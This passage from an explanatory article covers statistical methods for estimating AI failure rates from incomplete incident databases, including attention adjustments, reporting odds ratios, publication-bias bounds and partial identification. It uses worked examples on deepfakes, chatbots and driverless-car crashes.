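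Because incidents also cause attention, the adjustment can hide most of a real increase. Abraham and colleagues note that a single famous case, such as the Taylor Swift deepfake of January 2024, can raise worldwide attention tenfold. Suppose the true number of failures doubles from 100 to 200 a month while 5% reach the database, so reports rise from 5 to 10. If news of the failures raises searches by one standard deviation, the regression predicts 5 × 1.88, or 9.4 reports, from searches alone. After the adjustment, the doubling looks like an increase of 6%, the amount by which 10 exceeds 9.4.

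The database can also generate attention. A 2026 AIID blog post that called deepfake fraud "a default business model" led to a *Guardian* article four days later, with a headline about fraud on an industrial scale. An adjustment would be safer if it used changes in attention that AI failures don't cause, such as those caused by crowded news days.

Two further choices limit what the adjusted series can show. The predicted number of incidents includes the time terms, so subtracting it removes any smooth rise in the failure rate along with the effects of attention and exposure. The remainder is mostly departures from the trend. Abraham and colleagues also scaled the GitHub index to run from 10 to 100, which allows at most a tenfold increase in exposure over the eight years, however fast the use of deepfake software grew.

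From February to September 2025, the AIID recorded an average of 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the highest in the series, but the adjusted risk was close to its historical mean. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether deepfakes had become less risky per use or GitHub stars had grown faster than incidents.

### Rival biases in the insurance index

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* compares incidents with usage across generative AI. Its incident index averages AIID entries, lawsuits, and moderation figures from OpenAI and Anthropic. Its usage index averages numbers of users, messages, units of text processed, and business spending on AI models. Between 2023 and 2025 the incident index rose 3.8-fold and the usage index 19-fold, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell by about 80%. The paper concludes that the technology is probably becoming more reliable per use.

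The ratio still fell in 44 of 45 versions that left out one or two data series. This shows the result doesn't depend on one unusual series, but it can't rule out a bias that several series share. If underreporting to the AIID is growing, as the proposal suggests, part of the apparent gain in reliability comes from a fall in the reporting probability.

Moderation figures probably have the opposite bias. A company that spends more on detection finds more violations, even if users behave no worse, and its figures include harms it prevented. In the proposal's only comparison within one company, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports rose 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025 while daily messages rose 5.8-fold. Actions and reports per message fell by only 12%, so better detection could be hiding a much larger improvement, or a change in OpenAI's criteria could explain the whole fall.

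Dividing by total coverage also adjusts for changing attention. An OECD working paper, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, sorts the reports in AIM into 14 themes, such as privacy, child safety and cyberattacks, and classifies each theme's share of coverage as increasing, intermittent or declining. If the press doubles its coverage of every theme, the shares don't change, so this method removes the effect of a general rise in interest in AI.

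Shares add up to 100%, however, so one theme's share can fall just because reports about other themes grew faster. Suppose privacy accounts for 100 of 1,000 reports in one year and 150 of 3,000 in the next. Its share has halved even though privacy reports rose by half. We would need exposure and reporting probabilities for every theme to know whether privacy failures had become more or less frequent.

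### Reporting odds ratios

Drug-safety analysts, who also work from incomplete reports, often use the reporting odds ratio, which compares the mix of reactions reported for one drug with the mix reported for others. Here is an invented AI version with two chatbots:

| Reports | Dangerous medical advice | Privacy leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 40 | 20 |
| Chatbot B | 10 | 20 |

The reporting odds ratio for chatbot A and medical advice is (40 ÷ 20) ÷ (10 ÷ 20), or 4, with a 95% interval of about 1.6 to 10. Drug-safety analysts often treat an interval entirely above 1 as a signal worth investigating.

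Suppose these reports came from the following failures:

| True failures (reporting probability) | Dangerous medical advice | Privacy leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 2,000 (2%) | 5,000 (0.4%) |
| Chatbot B | 2,000 (0.5%) | 20,000 (0.1%) |

Chatbot A is more famous, so both kinds of failure are four times as likely to be reported for A as for B. Dangerous medical advice is also five times as likely to be reported as a privacy leak for either chatbot. Both factors cancel in the odds ratio, so it is 4 for the true failures as well as the reported ones. Exposure also cancels if both kinds of failure have the same denominator, such as total conversations.

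The reporting probabilities cancel only if each one is the product of a factor for the chatbot and a factor for the kind of failure. A scandal can break this condition by leading reporters to look specifically for bad medical advice from chatbot A. If the probability that such advice is reported doubles to 4%, the reporting odds ratio rises to 8 even though the failures themselves haven't changed.

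The ratio is easy to misread even when the reporting probabilities cancel. If the two chatbots have equal numbers of users, A gives dangerous medical advice exactly as often as B, and the ratio is 4 because A leaks private data a quarter as often. The ratio shows that dangerous medical advice makes up an unusually large share of A's failures. Investigators can use it to decide what to examine, but it can't show which chatbot is safer.

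The rows could be two years instead of two chatbots. A general increase in press interest would then cancel out, but a shift of interest from one kind of failure to another wouldn't. Chen and colleagues found that newsrooms turned from robots towards generative AI, so comparing those two subjects over time would be especially unreliable.

### Bounds on an average

For analysts who can't justify any one selection model, Copas and Jackson (2004) calculated the worst bias that a whole class of them allows. If a proportion p of all studies reached print, the bias in the pooled estimate is at most

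(sum of 1 ÷ σ) ÷ (sum of 1 ÷ σ²) × φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) ÷ p

The sums run over the published studies. For each study, σ² is the square of its standard error plus the variance of the true effects between studies. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with an area of p to its left, and φ is the height of the curve at that point. When all studies are equally precise, the first part of the formula is σ. The second part is the average of the top proportion p of a standard normal distribution, because in the worst case journals publish only the highest results.

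Suppose 16 published trials each have a σ of 8 percentage points and their pooled benefit is 10 points:

| Share of trials published | Unpublished trials | Largest possible bias, in σ | Largest possible bias, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 | 0.80 | 6.4 |
| 10% | 144 | 1.75 | 14.0 |
| 1% | 1,584 | 2.67 | 21.3 |
| 0.1% | 15,984 | 3.37 | 26.9 |

The benefit can't be entirely due to publication bias unless about 46 or more trials went unpublished. From the first row to the last, the largest possible bias grows about fourfold as the number of missing trials grows a thousandfold.

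Copas and Jackson assumed that more precise studies are at least as likely to be published as less precise ones. Hu and colleagues show that this assumption can fail when journals select studies by the ratio of the result to its standard error and true effects vary between studies. Their bound covers both kinds of selection. For selection on the ratio, it requires only that the chance of publication for any given true effect either never falls or never rises as the standard error grows, and that this direction changes at most once as the true effect increases.

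The worst case over the wider class has no simple formula, so a computer searches for it. In most of Hu and colleagues' simulations, the new range was one to three times as wide as the Copas–Jackson range. In their reanalysis of 14 trials of steroids for mothers at risk of premature birth, one common selection model gave a correction that exceeded the Copas–Jackson bound when the publication rate was below 40%. The new bound covered that model's corrections until the rate fell to about 10%.

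Mathur and VanderWeele (2020), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Publication Bias in Meta-Analyses*, ask how strongly journals would have to favour significant positive results to explain away a finding. They weight each result that is not both significant and positive by η, the assumed strength of the preference, and look for the η that brings the estimate to zero. In the earlier example, 50 significant results average 2.49 and 50 others average 0.70. With η = 5 the corrected average is 1.0. As η grows, the average approaches 0.70, so no preference of this kind, however strong, could reduce it to zero.

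Applying the same weighting to incidents would count each mild report η times. As η increases, the average severity could never fall below that of the mild reports, but the estimated number of failures would grow without limit.

Srivastava and Sah base their proposed range for unreported incidents on the work of the economist Charles Manski. Manski's approach, called partial identification, assumes as little as possible about the missing cases and accepts a range as the answer. For the share of failures that are severe, it starts from

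share severe = p × (share among reported failures) + (1 − p) × (share among unreported failures)

where p is the overall reporting probability. The share among unreported failures could be anything from 0 to 1. If 40 of 100 reported failures are severe and p is 50%, between 20% and 70% of all failures are severe. If p is 5%, the range is 2% to 97%, and the data say almost nothing. Adding an assumption can narrow the range a lot. If severe failures are at least as likely to be reported as mild ones, the true share can't exceed the reported 40%, so the range becomes 2% to 40%.

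Srivastava and Sah also mention the E-value, which measures how strong a hidden common cause would have to be to explain an association. If highly automated systems appear to cause harm three times as often as others, the E-value is 3 + √(3 × 2), or about 5.4. That number would be misleading here, because reporting differences distort the comparison more directly. If harm from highly automated systems is three times as likely to be reported, that alone explains the whole association.

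### Bounds on the number of failures

Reports alone give no upper limit on the number of failures, because the average reporting probability could be arbitrarily close to zero. Assuming a minimum for that probability gives a limit. With 50 reports, a minimum of 1% limits the estimate to 5,000 failures, or about 6,600 after allowing for chance variation in the number of reports. A minimum of 0.1% makes both limits ten times as high. The minimum must apply to the average over all failures, including kinds that never become public.

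For fraud, a floor might come from victim surveys. The FBI received about 42,000 complaints in 2024 and 62,000 in 2025 about a type of cryptocurrency scam that it associates with AI-generated media, although nobody knows how many of these scams used AI. Mengesha and colleagues cite surveys in which about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a consumer organisation. They use this share to suggest that there were roughly 850,000 victims in 2024 and 1.24 million in 2025. The surveys date from 2005 to 2017, so the share may have changed. If it was between 2% and 10% in 2025, there were between 620,000 and 3.1 million victims that year.

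The number of distinct, genuine failures in a database is a lower limit on the number that occurred. If 20 of a database's 100 entries are duplicates and 10 others describe events that AI didn't cause, the lower limit is 70. For chatbots and self-harm in 2025, AIM had 77 matching entries but only three individual cases.

A single entry can also stand for many failures. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to estimate how many people each entry covered. The model matched six AIID entries to wrongful arrests after mistaken facial recognition in each of 2022 and 2024, but its estimate of people harmed rose from 6 to between 15 and 71. The American Civil Liberties Union documented two such arrests in each year. An analyst who treated the model's estimate as a firm minimum could report a steep rise that depends on the model's interpretation of a few articles.

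Mengesha and colleagues argue that underreporting is so severe that a database probably gives a reasonable lower limit even if it overcounts somewhat. This is convincing for harmful chatbot conversations, where 77 is tiny beside 4 million. But for rare and well-documented harms, such as deaths in driverless-car crashes, a few duplicates could push the count above the true number.

### How much reporting must have changed to overturn a trend

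Even without knowing the reporting probability, we can calculate how much it would have to change to explain an entire trend in reports. If reports per unit of exposure fell to 0.58 of their earlier level, the true failure rate was unchanged only if the reporting probability also fell to 0.58 of its earlier level. If the reporting probability fell further, the failure rate rose.

| Comparison | Change in reports | Change in exposure | Apparent failure rate | Reporting change that would cancel the trend |
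|---|---|---|---|---|
| US driverless-car crashes, 2024 to 2025 | ×1.9 | ×3.3 | ×0.58 | Fall of 42% |
| Generative-AI incidents in the AIID against business spending on AI models, 2023 to 2025 | ×2.2 | ×25 | ×0.09 | Fall of 91% |
| OpenAI's moderation actions and reports against messages, 2024 to 2025 | ×5.1 | ×5.8 | ×0.88 | Fall of 12% |
| All AIID matches on chatbots and self-harm, 2024 to 2025 | ×6 | ×3 | ×2 | Doubling |

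Errors in measuring exposure matter as much as changes in reporting, and business spending is a poor measure of exposure for incidents that mostly involve consumers. If the relevant use grew only fivefold, a 57% fall in reporting would cancel the trend, rather than the 91% calculated above.

The one change we know of in driverless-car crash reporting came in June 2025, when the federal regulator stopped requiring reports of some minor crashes. Suppose half of 2025's miles came after the change. Then the true crash rate stayed at its 2024 level only if companies reported about 16% of the later crashes that the old rule would have covered. If 60% of the miles came after the change, the figure is about 30%. The new rule still covers crashes with more than $1,000 of damage, so the change probably didn't remove that many reports. An analyst could check by applying the new threshold to the 2024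 reports and comparing only the crashes that qualify in both years.

Other changes in reporting are harder to measure, but an analyst can state how large a change they consider plausible. If the reporting probability for driverless-car crashes could have risen or fallen by a factor of up to 1.5, the crash rate in 2025 was between 0.39 and 0.87 times its 2024 level, so it fell. If the factor could have been as large as 2, the range is 0.29 to 1.16, and the rate could have fallen or risen.
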